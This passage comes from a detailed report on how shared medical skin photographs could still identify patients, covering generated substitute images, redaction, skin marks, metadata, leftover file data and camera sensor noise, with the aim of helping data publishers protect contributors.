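of it. Suppose the closest real eye is at a distance of 0.20. The program accepts the generated picture if 60 real eyes are within 0.234, because none of them stands out as the source. If the closest is at 0.20 and the next at 0.30, it rejects the picture. A generated eye may therefore look very like a real student's, provided it looks almost as much like many others. Since each student supplied at most two pictures, the 60 must come from at least 30 people.

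The detection rate above 97% measures only how often the program flagged copies of the real photographs that the team had rotated, flipped or cropped. Nobody tried to identify a student from the pictures the program accepted.

The program rejected 1,348 of the 2,000 generated pictures, or about two thirds. The 652 it accepted were less realistic on a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. They scored 82.6, against 51.3 for the rejected pictures, where a lower score means closer to real photographs. Part of that gap may be due to the smaller number of accepted pictures, which tends to raise the score. In a manual check of 100 generated pictures, 13 showed the wrong eye or a mixture of left and right.

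In a trial, 24 optometry students picked the real photograph closest to a generated one, and their choices agreed with the program's similarity measure no more often than expected by chance. The program may therefore miss a resemblance that an acquaintance would notice.

The pictures also show no disease, because the students were volunteers rather than patients. The team leaves disease for later work. If only three patients in a hospital had a certain condition, a faithful picture of it would probably lie close to those three and far from everyone else, so the program would reject it. Pictures of the rarest conditions, which publishers most want to share, would therefore be the hardest to get past the program.

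### What a transformed picture loses

Teams that alter real images have measured the loss of clinical detail more directly, though again mostly on scans. In *Semantics versus Identity*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods after adjusting each until matching software succeeded only 10% of the time. Their own method kept the most clinical information. With that method, the AUC for classifying disease (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) fell from 87.2 to 86.1 in one chest X-ray collection, from 84.8 to 73.7 in another, and from 81.5 to 65.2 in a collection of retinal photographs. Allowing the matching software to succeed 20% of the time recovered only a little of the loss, with the retinal figure rising to 69.6.

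*LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) reports a smaller loss of diagnostic performance, but weaker protection. The system replaces the part of an X-ray's internal representation that seems to carry identity with a blend from two other patients. Matching software trained on the altered X-rays still linked them to other X-rays of the same patient with an AUC of 0.791, down from 0.974 for the originals. A diagnostic model trained on the altered X-rays scored 0.786 on real patients, against 0.812 for one trained on the originals. About half of that loss occurred even when the X-rays passed through the system with identity unchanged. Most findings were detected nearly as well, but detection of emphysema became noticeably worse.

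They also tested an older method, PriCheXy-Net, whose developers had reported an AUC of 0.577 for matching an altered X-ray to its original. Against attackers who had trained on the method's output, the AUC was 0.784. A publisher who tests a substitute only against existing software can therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gives. Supporters of restricted access make the same argument about time.

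Skin is harder still, because disease shows up in its colour and texture. *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) reviews 18 studies of software that replaces a face with an artificial one. It also tests two of the best public systems on photographs of skin disease. One carried over the pose and expression but not the redness and pigment that a dermatologist would look for. The other kept the skin of the forehead but lost much of the detail lower on the face. The review covers work only up to May 2021, and image generators have improved greatly since. Its results may therefore not reflect what is possible now, but they still indicate what a publisher must check.

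One reply is that a substitute only has to be good enough for its purpose. About 85% of the optometry students who saw the most convincing set of generated eyes thought them suitable for teaching. A developer could also train a model on substitutes and test it on real photographs in a secure environment, as Paul and colleagues did on a smaller scale with unaltered X-rays. This would limit the damage from lost detail, but only for diseases whose signs the substitutes preserve.

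The other serious objection is that the generator may leak real photographs, since image models can memorise and reproduce their training pictures. Uschmann and colleagues respond by keeping the generator and the real photographs inside the hospital and releasing only the pictures that the rejection program accepts. Patients' protection therefore depends on how well that program works, and the team offers no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. Somebody also still has to guard the real photographs.

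### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three approaches can accept that some risk remains and that some pictures are worth sharing. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which someone re-identified a participant without that participant's help, yet its oversight committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the risk. The supporters disagree largely about five questions of fact.

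- What does redaction leave? Open release depends on the remaining skin being hard to recognise. If a sister or a matching program can still pick out the forearm, then publishers have to restrict or replace the picture.
- What do web checks miss? A single named copy that the search overlooks turns a hard matching problem into an easy one, and no later improvement in software is needed.
- Do hidden attributes stay hidden? Publishers merge small groups by age, sex and race in the accompanying answers, but the photograph may reveal the same facts to anyone who looks at it, or to a model that estimates them.
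- How much do models leak? Restricting the photographs achieves less if a diagnostic model trained on them, and then released, gives away who was in the collection. Substitute images face the same difficulty with their generators.
- Who would attack, and what do they already know? Someone who fears mainly bulk attackers can be fairly relaxed about a close-up of a rash. Someone who fears a former partner with a grudge will want an application form between that person and the pictures, whatever the software can do.

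## What still identifies a person after faces, tattoos and text are covered

Redaction can only remove what a reviewer recognises as identifying. Even if the staff who check the woman's three photographs make no mistakes, they will cover the name on the pharmacy bag and any part of her face but leave the scar, the pale band from her watch, the kitchen tiles and the skin itself. Researchers have measured how well people and software can recognise some of what remains, but most of the measurements concern faces, and the test conditions usually made recognition easier than it would be with a contributed photograph.

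### Faces with some features covered

Doctors have published photographs with a black bar across the patient's eyes since the mid-twentieth century. In *How much of a face is a face*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bar still protects patients now that software can fill in what it hides. They used software to locate the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth in 10,000 computer-generated faces, then covered each face in 15 different ways. Fourteen of these hid part of the face, ranging from a single feature to most of it, and one hid the whole face.

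They filled each covered area with random noise, so that nothing of the original remained there. They then instructed Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to fill in a realistic face that matched the surrounding skin. They made 15 reconstructions of each face and dropped any face for which one failed, which left 8,702 faces and 130,530 reconstructions. They used a free face-verification program to compare each reconstruction with the picture it came from.

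| Features covered | Reconstructions that the program matched to the original |
|---|---|
| Any single feature | 97.98% to 99.93% |
| Eyes only | 98.87% |
| Three features | 47.33% to 71.45% |
| Eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth | 33.93% |

The program matched all but about 98 of the 8,702 faces when only the eyes were covered, and it still matched about 2,950 when all four features were covered. Covering more skin helped little, as one mask that hid nearly twice the area of the four-feature mask produced a similar match rate.

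The eyes-only result mostly reflects the uncovered part of the face, because the program compared a reconstruction with its own original, and the two were nearly identical outside the bar. An attacker normally has a different photograph of the person, taken in other lighting and from another angle, and Cho and colleagues accept that matching it is harder. They ran no comparison without the generator, so readers cannot tell how much the reconstruction contributed.

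The faces were synthetic too. Their creator made them with an earlier version of Stable Diffusion and refined them with a second generator. A related program may fill gaps in such faces more accurately than in real ones, and Cho and colleagues note that synthetic faces may have fewer natural irregularities. Nearly all the faces looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression.

The program would also be less reliable in a large search than in verifying whether two photographs show the same person. It is right 99.38% of the time on a standard test of face pairs, but if it accepted strangers at a rate of about 0.6%, a search through a million named faces would return about 6,000 false matches. Better matchers exist, however, and Clunie and colleagues advise publishers to assume that near-perfect face recognition is possible for certain uses.

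The study shows that a bar over the eyes leaves almost everything a matcher needs, though it does not estimate how likely someone is to identify a patient from a partly covered face. A publisher who wants to keep the cheeks visible has to cover at least the four main features together, and even then should not assume that this prevents identification.

SCIN's staff covered facial areas, but contributors could still report a problem on the "Head / Neck", and a picture of the scalp or throat can show much besides the face. Clunie and colleagues cite research suggesting that hair, head outline, neck and shoulders all affect recognition, and that ear shape can serve as a biometric identifier. They also quote an earlier writer's demanding test of anonymity, which is whether patients could recognise their own pictures. The woman with the scar would probably recognise her forearm, so her picture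 would probably fail this test.

### Moles, scars and freckles

Skin marks can be very distinctive in principle. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone has exactly five moles on the inside of the left forearm, scattered at random, and that a photograph shows which of 100 small patches of skin contains each mole. The number of possible patterns is

100! / (5! × 95!) ≈ 75 million

With 75 million possible mole patterns, only three or four of the 260 million American adults would share any one. If the arm is slightly turned and an attacker can place each mole only within one of 25 larger patches, the number of patterns falls to about 53,000, and nearly 5,000 adults would share each. Neither number of people is an estimate for real arms, because moles are not scattered evenly and people have different numbers of them. The drop in the number of patterns still shows why the angle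 and sharpness of a photograph matter so much.

Identical twins are useful for measuring how much skin marks help identify someone, because little else separates their faces. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In NIST tests, most programs accepted one twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, even when set to accept only 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Yet identical twins generally have moles and freckles in different places.

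Srinivas and colleagues, whose work is part of that review, tried to tell twins apart using only the moles, freckles and scars on their faces. When people marked these by hand, the equal error rate was between 24% and 35%, and when software found them it was about 27%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where software rejects two photos of the same person as often as it accepts photos of two different people. The portraits were high-resolution, with an average of 567 pixels between the pupils.

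An error rate of 24% is far too high for a search. At that rate, an attacker who compared a photo of one named person's forearm with the 5,033 contributions in SCIN would get about 1,200 false matches, and comparing one SCIN photo with a million named forearms would produce about 240,000. Brahmbhatt and colleagues reached 96% accuracy by training a neural network to detect marks and recording each mark's type and position. But they used only 319 images from 74 pairs of twins and chose the best picture of each person. Even a 4% error rate would produce about 200 false matches in SCIN.

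All these results come from faces. An arm or a back has more room for moles, which should make the pattern more distinctive, but it has no eyes or nose that software can use as reference points to measure the moles' positions. Another study in the same review found that marks improved accuracy more for twins than for unrelated people, whose faces already differ in other ways. A forearm resembles the twins' case because it has few other distinguishing features.

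People seem to use skin marks more than face-recognition software does. In one experiment, 25 volunteers looked at pairs of pictures and judged whether they showed one person or two identical twins. They were right 93% of the time on average. They cited moles, scars or freckles for more than 40% of the pairs they judged correctly, but for only 15% of those they got wrong. Zang and colleagues tested current face matchers on pictures of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, 43 of which had a mark that could distinguish the twins. The matchers were right a little over 76% of the time and did not use the marks. They work from face pictures 112 pixels wide, in which a freckle can nearly disappear.

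Someone who knows the patient has an advantage over an attacker matching photographs in bulk. A sister knows which scar to look for, while the most widely available matching software was built for faces and does not match scars. Khorsandi and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as recognition tools improve.

### Hands, fingerprints and half-covered tattoos

SCIN's form lets contributors say that the problem is on the palm, the back of the hand or the sole of the foot. Skin on the palms and soles has ridges, and a sharp close-up may record them. The ridges on an adult's fingertip are about half a millimetre apart, and a standard fingerprint scanner records about 20 pixels per millimetre. If a palm 10 centimetres wide fills the short side of a 12-megapixel phone picture, which is about 3,000 pixels, the picture contains

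3,000 / 100 = 30 pixels per millimetre

The photograph can have a higher resolution than a fingerprint scanner. Poor focus, the curve of the fingers, file compression and the disease itself will often degrade the ridges, and a publisher may shrink the picture before release. If the ridges do survive, a reviewer who sees the picture scaled down to fit an ordinary screen might miss them.

Clunie and colleagues list fingerprints, along with faces and tattoos, as things that publishers should check for, but Ward and colleagues do not mention fingerprints. Covering the fingertips would remove little useful detail when the rash is in the middle of the palm, but a lot in eczema of the fingers, where the fine blisters and scaling that a dermatologist wants to see are about as small as the fingerprint ridges.

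A clear ridge pattern is useful only to someone who has fingerprints to compare it with. Police forces and border agencies hold large named collections, but journalists and data sellers normally do not. Against the attackers considered so far, publishing a palm is therefore less risky than publishing an equally sharp face. A publisher worried about governments, or a future leak of a fingerprint database, would rank them differently.

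Hands have other features that might identify a person, such as their creases, proportions and visible veins. Lancaster University's *Hand Datasets* describes one collection that researchers can use to develop hand recognition software. It contains 11,076 photographs of the palms and backs of 190 people's hands, labelled by person and all taken against a white background from about the same distance. These conditions are much better than those in photographs contributors take at home, and 190 people are far fewer than the thousands whose images were used for the successful chest X-ray and retina systems. An error rate from such a collection would therefore be a best case for the attacker. Veins are a particularly doubtful clue here because they show only faintly in ordinary photographs, and swelling or inflammation may hide them.

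Tattoos are easier to recognise than any of these marks, and reviewers know to look for them, but they are difficult to cover completely. If a patch leaves one edge showing, a friend may recognise the tattoo from its colours, style and position. Software may also be able to identify the tattoo from a fragment, since matching methods often compare local detail.

Even a patch that completely covers an identifying feature reveals the feature's rough size and place on the body. Someone who knows that a colleague has a small tattoo on the left wrist could look for a small patch on a left wrist, so the patch is a quasi-identifier. Cropping avoids this when the skin condition is far enough from the feature. Inpainting, used on some pictures in the African PASSION collection, can hide that there was ever a tattoo, but it puts invented skin into a medical photograph.

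### Writing, rooms and clothes

Character-recognition software first finds areas of a picture that look like writing, then tries to read them. A publisher who masks all writing needs only the first step, and this seems to be roughly what Ward and colleagues did in their partly automated process. The software can still miss some writing. Clunie and colleagues explain that it works best on printed characters in straight lines, such as a name stamped by a scanner in the corner of an ultrasound image. Labels and rulers in skin photographs may lie at any angle. Small print and handwriting also cause mistakes, and a name can appear on jewellery.

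Some publishers want to keep harmless text, such as the millimetre marks on a ruler, so their software must separate it from personal text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web pictures that developers use to train AI models. The team extracted the text from a sample of 12.8 million pictures and searched it with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data. Presidio flagged random strings of digits as identity or account numbers, so the team had to check the results by eye. It can also miss personal details that don't fit its patterns, and the analysis covered only English text. A masking program that relies on such a tool would hide some harmless text and leave some names visible.

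After staff cover the name on a pharmacy bag, its colours may still show which chain it came from, and a visitor may recognise the room. Europol, the EU's police agency, asks the public to identify where background objects in pictures of child sexual abuse come from, to help trace victims and offenders. A skin photograph would rarely attract that much effort, but the method shows that a picture can reveal a place even if it contains no faces or text.

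AI models have made such guesses easier. They can often identify the region in an ordinary outdoor photograph from its plants, road markings and buildings. A close-up taken indoors gives them much less to go on. A light switch or wall socket might reveal the country and little more, which doesn't help identify anyone in SCIN because all its contributors are from the United States. A view through a window could help a great deal.

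Google told SCIN's contributors that its reviewers would remove background features as well as landmarks. The reviewers' task was hardest in pictures taken from further back, which are also more likely to show clothes.

Clothes can link pictures of the same person. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, studied software that police use to find a particular object, such as a car or a bag, in hours of video. They trained several search models on collections that contained no people, then tested whether the models could find other pictures of a given person. Computer scientists call this task person re-identification, although it is really linkage. The best result was a mean average precision of 87.2%. This measure is close to 100% when the right pictures come at the top of the results for nearly every search, and it falls when wrong ones come first.

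Nguyen and colleagues then tried to prevent this matching of people. They trained a model to give dissimilar embeddings to pictures of the same person, and excluded pictures it recognised as showing people from the searchable index. Together these steps cut the model's accuracy at matching people to below 2%. But searches could still partly succeed if the user supplied an image cropped to part of a person, a piece of clothing or an accessory.

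The models may not have learned this entirely from objects. One was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI originally trained on pictures from the web, many of which would have shown people. Where the ability came from matters little to a publisher, since anyone can download such models. The comparison with skin photographs is looser. Clothes link pictures taken on the same day much better than pictures taken a year apart, so the risk is greatest for a contributor who posted another picture in the same clothes that day.

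### How much reviewers and software miss

CommonPool provides the best measurement of automatic redaction at scale. Its curators ran a free face detector over all the pictures and released the position of every face it found. The download script then blurs those areas. In the curators' own tests, the detector found 90.5% of faces, and 75.9% of the areas it marked were faces. Amazon's commercial detector scored 93.8% and 86.1%.

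Hong and colleagues checked the result on 100,000 random pictures. The curators' detector had marked a face in about 25,000 of them. Amazon's detector found faces in 1,445 pictures where the curators' detector had found none. The team inspected these and counted 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings or cartoons, and 234 false alarms. At that rate, the blurring misses the faces in between 100 million and 119 million pictures across the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon's detector misses faces too.

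Most of the missed faces were too small for reliable recognition, covering less than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20. But the team also found many sharp ones, and 52 of the 854 pictures had a name in the caption or the picture itself. The pixels in the missed faces were also darker on average. The audit did not separate poor lighting from dark skin, which would matter to anyone using the same method on a collection of skin photographs.

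A smaller check found a higher miss rate. While looking for captions that linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexuality, the team came across 139 pictures that showed a face. The detector had marked no face in 20 of them (14%).

People reviewed SCIN's photographs one by one, which is impossible with CommonPool's 12.8 billion images, so CommonPool's miss rates don't predict SCIN's. A person can also notice an unusual wall or a wedding ring, which a face detector isn't designed to find, but may miss such details when tired.

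*The Mole Mapper Study, mobile phone skin imaging and melanoma risk data* (Webster, Suver and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to measuring human review. Volunteers used an iPhone app to photograph their moles next to a coin or another object of known size. At least two curators independently examined each of the 3,274 photographs, and the team withheld the 852 (26%) that at least one curator thought identifiable.

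That is about five times the share of identifying pictures that the earlier rough calculation assumed for SCIN. If 26% of the 10,408 pictures submitted to SCIN, or about 2,700, had contained something identifying, two rounds of review that each missed a tenth would have let about 27 through. The real share in SCIN was probably lower, because Google asked contributors to leave out identifying features. Mole Mapper's users also measured more moles on the forearms and face than anywhere else.

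Two independent curators also make it possible to estimate what both of them missed:

(flagged only by the first × flagged only by the second) / flagged by both

If both curators had flagged the same 700 of the 852 photographs and each had flagged another 76 alone, they would have missed about 8 identifiable photographs. If they had agreed on only 400 and each had flagged another 226 alone, the estimate would be about 128. Webster and colleagues report the total but not the split, so either split is possible. As with the earlier estimate for two rounds of review, the true number missed would probably be higher than the estimate.

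Reviewers can only be consistent about what their instructions mention, and the instructions vary from one team to the next.

| Collection | What reviewers looked for by name | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| SCIN, in Ward and colleagues | Facial areas, tattoos, landmarks, writing | Covered it |
| Mole Mapper, in Webster and colleagues | Eyes, about half a face, a full ear, distinctive jewellery, tattoos, two or more unusual background patterns, other people, handwriting, signs | Withheld the picture |
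| Stanford cases, in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* | Full face, birthmark, piercing, tattoo | Cropped or removed the picture |
| *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* | Face, whole body parts with tattoos | Cropped or discarded the picture |
| HAM10000, in Tschandl and colleagues | Clothing, jewellery, tattoos | Excluded the picture |

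Most of these lists give examples rather than complete rules, so a careful reviewer could cover more. But only Mole Mapper's list includes ears, and none of the five includes scars or fingerprints. The scar on the woman's wrist might still be visible after all five reviews. Some of the differences are sensible, since a dermoscopic image is very unlikely to contain an ear, and covering every scar would ruin a collection meant for studying scars.

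Mole Mapper had strict rules and also restricted access to its photographs. Researchers must register, pass a short quiz, publish a statement of what they intend to do, and get an ethics board to review their plan. SCIN, which anyone can download, explicitly named fewer identifying features.

### Patches, blurring and pixelation

The method of covering matters as much as how much is covered. If a solid patch replaces the original pixels and the publisher saves the result as a single flat picture, nobody can get those pixels back. Image generators can paint something plausible over the patch, as in the Vanderbilt study, but only by inferring it from the surroundings. This might reproduce the shape of a nose fairly well, but it can't recover a covered mole beside it.

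Blurring and pixelation keep part of the information. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and pixelation replaces each small block with its average colour. The original pixels can't be recovered from one block's average, because many combinations give the same average, but a pixelated face or label contains many blocks, which together rule out most alternatives. What remains may be enough to pick out a face among a clinic's 40 patients, or a six-digit record number. A stronger blur reduces the risk, but a weak one gives very little protection.

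Text can also be recoverable under a cover that looks solid. Clunie and colleagues warn that a microscope slide label blacked out with a marker pen before scanning may look completely dark on a screen but become legible when somebody enhances the image. The same can happen when a contributor scribbles over a name in a phone picture with a half-transparent digital pen.

CommonPool's blurring is also optional, which is a more basic problem. The collection consists of web addresses, and each user downloads the original pictures. The script blurs faces by default, but users can switch this off. The released face positions, meant to protect people, also show users exactly where the faces are. SCIN avoids this by releasing pictures that staff have already redacted.

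### The clinical cost of covering faces

Redaction also removes medical information. Ward and colleagues do not report how many SCIN pictures staff deleted because redaction left no skin condition visible, so readers cannot compare this loss with the privacy gained.

The loss mainly affects diseases of the face. Park and colleagues mention acne, rosacea and melasma, which causes dark patches. The 100 conditions used for SCIN's search advertisements include all three, along with cold sores, perioral dermatitis (a rash around the mouth) and angular cheilitis (cracking at the corners of the mouth). A mask over the mouth hides the skin a doctor would want to see for the last three.

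Cho and colleagues hope that covering only the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth will leave enough of the forehead and cheeks visible for the images to be useful. This could work for acne on the cheeks if the publisher can accept the remaining risk. It would do little for diseases around the eyes, where the affected area is itself identifying. When de-identification is impossible, the team suggests telling patients before they consent which methods of hiding a face exist and how well each works.

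Blurring faces does less harm to general AI models than to dermatology models. CommonPool's curators trained image models with and without blurred faces and got similar results on their standard tests. Those tests mostly do not depend on the texture of facial skin, so the results do not show that blurring is harmless in dermatology.

Covering also alters the pictures that are kept. If staff place patches mainly on pictures of the head, a model trained on them could learn to associate patches with scalp or neck conditions. It would then do worse on a patient's own unedited photograph. Developers can check for this by adding patches to pictures of other body parts and seeing whether the model's diagnosis changes.

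### A rash on a bare forearm

Defenders of open release have a good case for one very common kind of picture, the close-up in which skin fills the frame and no jewellery, tattoo, writing or furniture is visible. To identify someone from a close-up of a rash on their forearm, a stranger would need a large collection of forearm photos labelled with names and software that could match them despite changes in angle and light. The best error rates for matching skin marks come from sharp portraits and are still too high for a large search. Clunie and colleagues call the matching of skin texture in dermoscopic images "a hypothetical threat".

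This reply is strong today against an attacker working in bulk. It is weaker against someone who already has good pictures of one person's arms, and it does not apply to an acquaintance who remembers a scar. It could also weaken as software improves. Clunie and colleagues note that methods for recognising the fine detail of facial skin could be generalised to any part of the body. The search models that learned to match people without any people in their latest training data are a reason to expect this sooner. An attacker may not need thousands of labelled forearm photographs, because a general model might match forearms passably well.

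The reply also applies to only part of a collection like SCIN, because Google asked each contributor for a picture from further back as well. A publisher could release the close-ups openly and keep the wider pictures for approved researchers. The open version would then not show dermatologists how far a rash had spread or where it was on the body, although about 70% of SCIN's contributors reported details of the problem, and the affected body part was among those they gave most often. Publishers could measure how much diagnostic accuracy falls without the wider pictures and use the result to decide whether releasing them is worth the risk.

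## What still links a photograph to its owner after metadata is removed

A close-up of a bare forearm may show a stranger nothing useful, but the file also contains EXIF metadata. Clunie and colleagues note that this metadata can include the photographer's identity as well as the time, device and location.

Suppose the woman with the rash photographed her arm in her kitchen on a June evening and then cropped the picture. Her file might contain the following. (The record is invented, and phones differ in what they write.)

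| Field | Example | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 June 2023, 20:33:12 | When she had the rash |
| GPS position | Latitude and longitude | Where she lives |
| Make, model, software | Google Pixel 7, software version | Which phone she owned, and how recently she had updated it |
| Maker notes | Settings in the manufacturer's own format, sometimes with a serial number | Which other pictures came from the same phone |
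| Owner or artist | Usually blank on a phone, but some camera owners fill it in | Her name |
| Thumbnail | A copy about 160 pixels wide | What she cropped out, if the editing app kept the old thumbnail |
| Edit history | Cropped in an editing app at 20:41 | That something is missing |

The GPS position is the most dangerous metadata field. Phones commonly record it to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 centimetres, but the real error is several metres outdoors and more indoors. The position may therefore identify a house but not a particular flat in a tower block. An attacker could look up thousands of such addresses in property records without opening any of the pictures.

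The date helps an acquaintance more. SCIN collected submissions over 251 days, so the 5,033 contributions that Google released average about 20 a day. Someone who remembered the day the woman complained about her arm would have about 20 contributions to look through, and someone who also knew the hour would often be left with only hers.

Even ordinary metadata fields can distinguish people when combined. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) sorted pictures from four recent phone models by size, lens, software version and which EXIF fields were present. They found 125 combinations, 102 of which came from only one user each. The sample was small, and one phone can produce several combinations as its owner changes settings or updates the software, so many of the 102 would have other users in a larger sample.

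A clinic's camera photographs hundreds of patients, so its serial number leads to the clinic. A phone usually belongs to the person in the picture or somebody close to them, so a serial number is much more revealing in SCIN than in a hospital collection.

### Deleting the block or writing a new file

A JPEG file, the usual format for phone pictures, is made up of segments, one of which normally holds the EXIF block. Software can delete that segment without changing the compressed picture, so the image loses no quality. Clunie and colleagues warn that other segments can also carry information, including a newer kind that records where a picture came from and can hold embedded files. They advise publishers to remove any segment they do not recognise as safe.

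The alternative is to decode the picture into pixels and write a new file containing only those pixels. This is more thorough, but saving as JPEG again loses a little detail. The publisher first has to turn the picture the right way up, because phones often store it sideways and record the correct orientation in EXIF. The software must also not copy the old metadata into the new file, as many image editors do by default.

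Ward and colleagues do not say which method they used for SCIN's pictures. Contributors could take a new picture or choose one from their photo library, so some files had probably been through editing or messaging apps before Google received them.

### Thumbnails and the ends of old files

If staff cover a face in the main picture but the editing program keeps the old thumbnail, the file still contains a small copy with the face uncovered. In a thumbnail 160 pixels wide, a face that fills a quarter of the width is about 40 pixels across. The CommonPool audit considered faces less than 20 pixels wide too small for reliable recognition, and a friend might well recognize someone from a face twice that width.

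*The Acropalypse vulnerability in Windows Snip and Sketch, lessons for developer-centered security* (2023), a post on the University College London security blog Bentham's Gaze, mentions that its author found a problem with JPEG thumbnails as early as 2004. The post is mainly about a flaw that researchers Simon Aarons and David Buchanan disclosed in March 2023 in Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones.

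When a user cropped a screenshot, Markup wrote the smaller picture over the beginning of the old file. Earlier versions of Android emptied an existing file before writing to it, but a later version left the old contents in place by default, so the end of the original screenshot remained after the new one. Image viewers ignored this leftover data, but Buchanan found a way to reconstruct part of the original from it. In an example from *How to avoid the aCropalypse* (2023), by the security company Trail of Bits, the leftover data took up about a third of a one-megabyte file.

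Aarons demonstrated the Pixel flaw on a picture of a credit card with the number blacked out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bug Makes Windows 11 Snipping Tool Images Recoverable After Editing*, he recovered about 80% of the original image, including the number. Windows had a similar bug in an unrelated program. Google fixed the Pixel flaw, but Kaspersky's *The secret's out* notes that an update cannot repair screenshots that people have already shared. A publisher of open data would have the same problem with any affected file in its collection.

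The flaw affected screenshots rather than ordinary camera pictures, so it would reach a medical dataset mainly through a contributor who photographed a rash, took a screenshot of the photograph and cropped the screenshot. Still, it is a good reason to write a new file rather than delete metadata from the old one. Deleting the EXIF block would have left the old data in place, whereas decoding the visible picture and saving only those pixels removes it. Betts reports in *Filter PNGs for Acropalypse using Compute@Edge* that his company's image optimiser removed the leftover data this way, although nobody had designed it to.

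### Names and dates outside the picture

Clunie and colleagues list four places where identifying information can leak: the file name, the metadata inside the file, the visible picture, and any separate table released with it. Emptying the EXIF block removes only part of this information.

The clearest documented cases involve file names. Ten women let a St. Louis plastic surgeon publish before-and-after pictures of their breasts without their names, and later sued her. *St Louis area women sue surgeon* (2012) reports that a Google search for a patient's name could find her pictures, in at least some cases because the file name included her name. ABA Journal's *Medical Photos May Be Posted Online with Patient Names* adds that the surgeon blamed the company that ran her website, which managed sites for more than 2,500 healthcare providers. The local newspaper found the problem on many of those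 sites.

*Nude Before-and-After Photos Spur Lawsuit*, a news item from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, reports a Pittsburgh patient's allegation that a stranger identified her from the file names on her surgeon's website and sent her pictures to her friends on Facebook.

These were clinic websites rather than research datasets, and nobody had removed the names, which are direct identifiers. Still, strangers could put names to the medical photographs without face recognition.

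File names can also reveal when a photograph was taken, because many phones name each picture after the date and time, to the second. A publisher who deletes the EXIF date but keeps the file name therefore still releases the date. Scrambling the name with a fixed formula doesn't prevent this, because a year has only about 31.5 million seconds and a computer can quickly try the formula on every one. Random new names avoid the problem.

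Dates in an accompanying table are harder to handle because researchers may need them. US privacy rules let a publisher who follows their standard list of removals keep the year of a medical event but not the day. Where the time between two pictures matters, publishers often move all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. Clunie and colleagues describe how this can fail when software also shifts a publicly known date in free text, such as the publication date of a guideline. If a guideline published on 1 January 2010 now appears with the date 15 March 2010, a reader can work out that the shift is 73 days and restore every other date for that patient.

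SCIN avoids most of this because each contributor appears once and it asks about duration instead of recording any history. A copy of SCIN on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has a year column, but it adds no information because all the contributions arrived in 2023.

### The pattern that a sensor leaves

Even a new file with a random name still carries some information about the camera in its pixels. Manufacturing leaves every pixel of a sensor slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbours, and the differences stay much the same for years. Police laboratories use this pattern, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), to test whether a suspect's camera took a picture.

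The method starts with several pictures from a known camera. For each one, software makes a smoothed copy and subtracts it from the original, which leaves mostly noise. It then averages the results:

camera pattern = average of (picture − smoothed picture)

Averaging the noise from several pictures taken with the same camera reduces the random noise but keeps the sensor's fixed pattern. With 20 pictures, the random part falls to about 1/√20, or 22%, of its size in a single picture. Software then extracts the noise from the questioned picture and measures how closely it matches the camera's pattern.

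Matching a photograph to a camera by its sensor noise (PRNU) worked very well on older cameras. With good reference pictures and the usual cut-off score of 60, fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons with the wrong camera gave a false match. But newer phones heavily process each picture, and phones of the same model can leave similar traces. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, tested more than 33,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and found high rates of false matches for most brands, including Samsung, Huawei, Canon and Nikon.

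Loison and colleagues tested whether the sensor's pattern remained detectable after image processing. They used 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, and compared each picture only with phones of the same model and software version. To keep false matches at 5%, they had to raise the cut-off from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. With the usual score, they identified only 11% to 53% of the true matches. They then subtracted the picture's average score against the other phones in the group, which removes much of what the phones have in common. This raised the share to between 44% and 94%, with the largest gains on iPhones.

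These conditions favour an attacker. No group had more than six phones, and the phone that took the picture was always among them. Its high score counted against every wrong candidate, making them easier to reject. An attacker looking for a particular person would usually not have this advantage, since the target is probably not in the dataset.

If 500 of SCIN's contributions came from the same model and software version as the target's phone, a search would wrongly match about 25 of them even at a 5% error rate. The attacker would also have to know which 500 to compare, and the easiest way to find out is to read the model and version in the EXIF block. Deleting the metadata therefore also makes the sensor pattern harder to use, although a picture's size and processing may still suggest the model.

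Resizing weakens the pattern further. *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) tested whether software could identify which of 76 cameras had taken a picture, given five reference pictures from each. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Picture size after resizing | Standard comparison right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 × 1,400 pixels | 59% | 71% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 41% | 48% |
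| 768 × 768 pixels | 13% | 20% |

A publisher could therefore reduce the risk by releasing smaller pictures, which would make little difference to some developers. *The Role of DICOM in Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease* (Caffery, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions skin models that take images of 224, 448 or 1,024 pixels a side. However, dermatologists who want to see fine scaling would lose detail, and some risk would remain, since 13% is still about ten times better than guessing.

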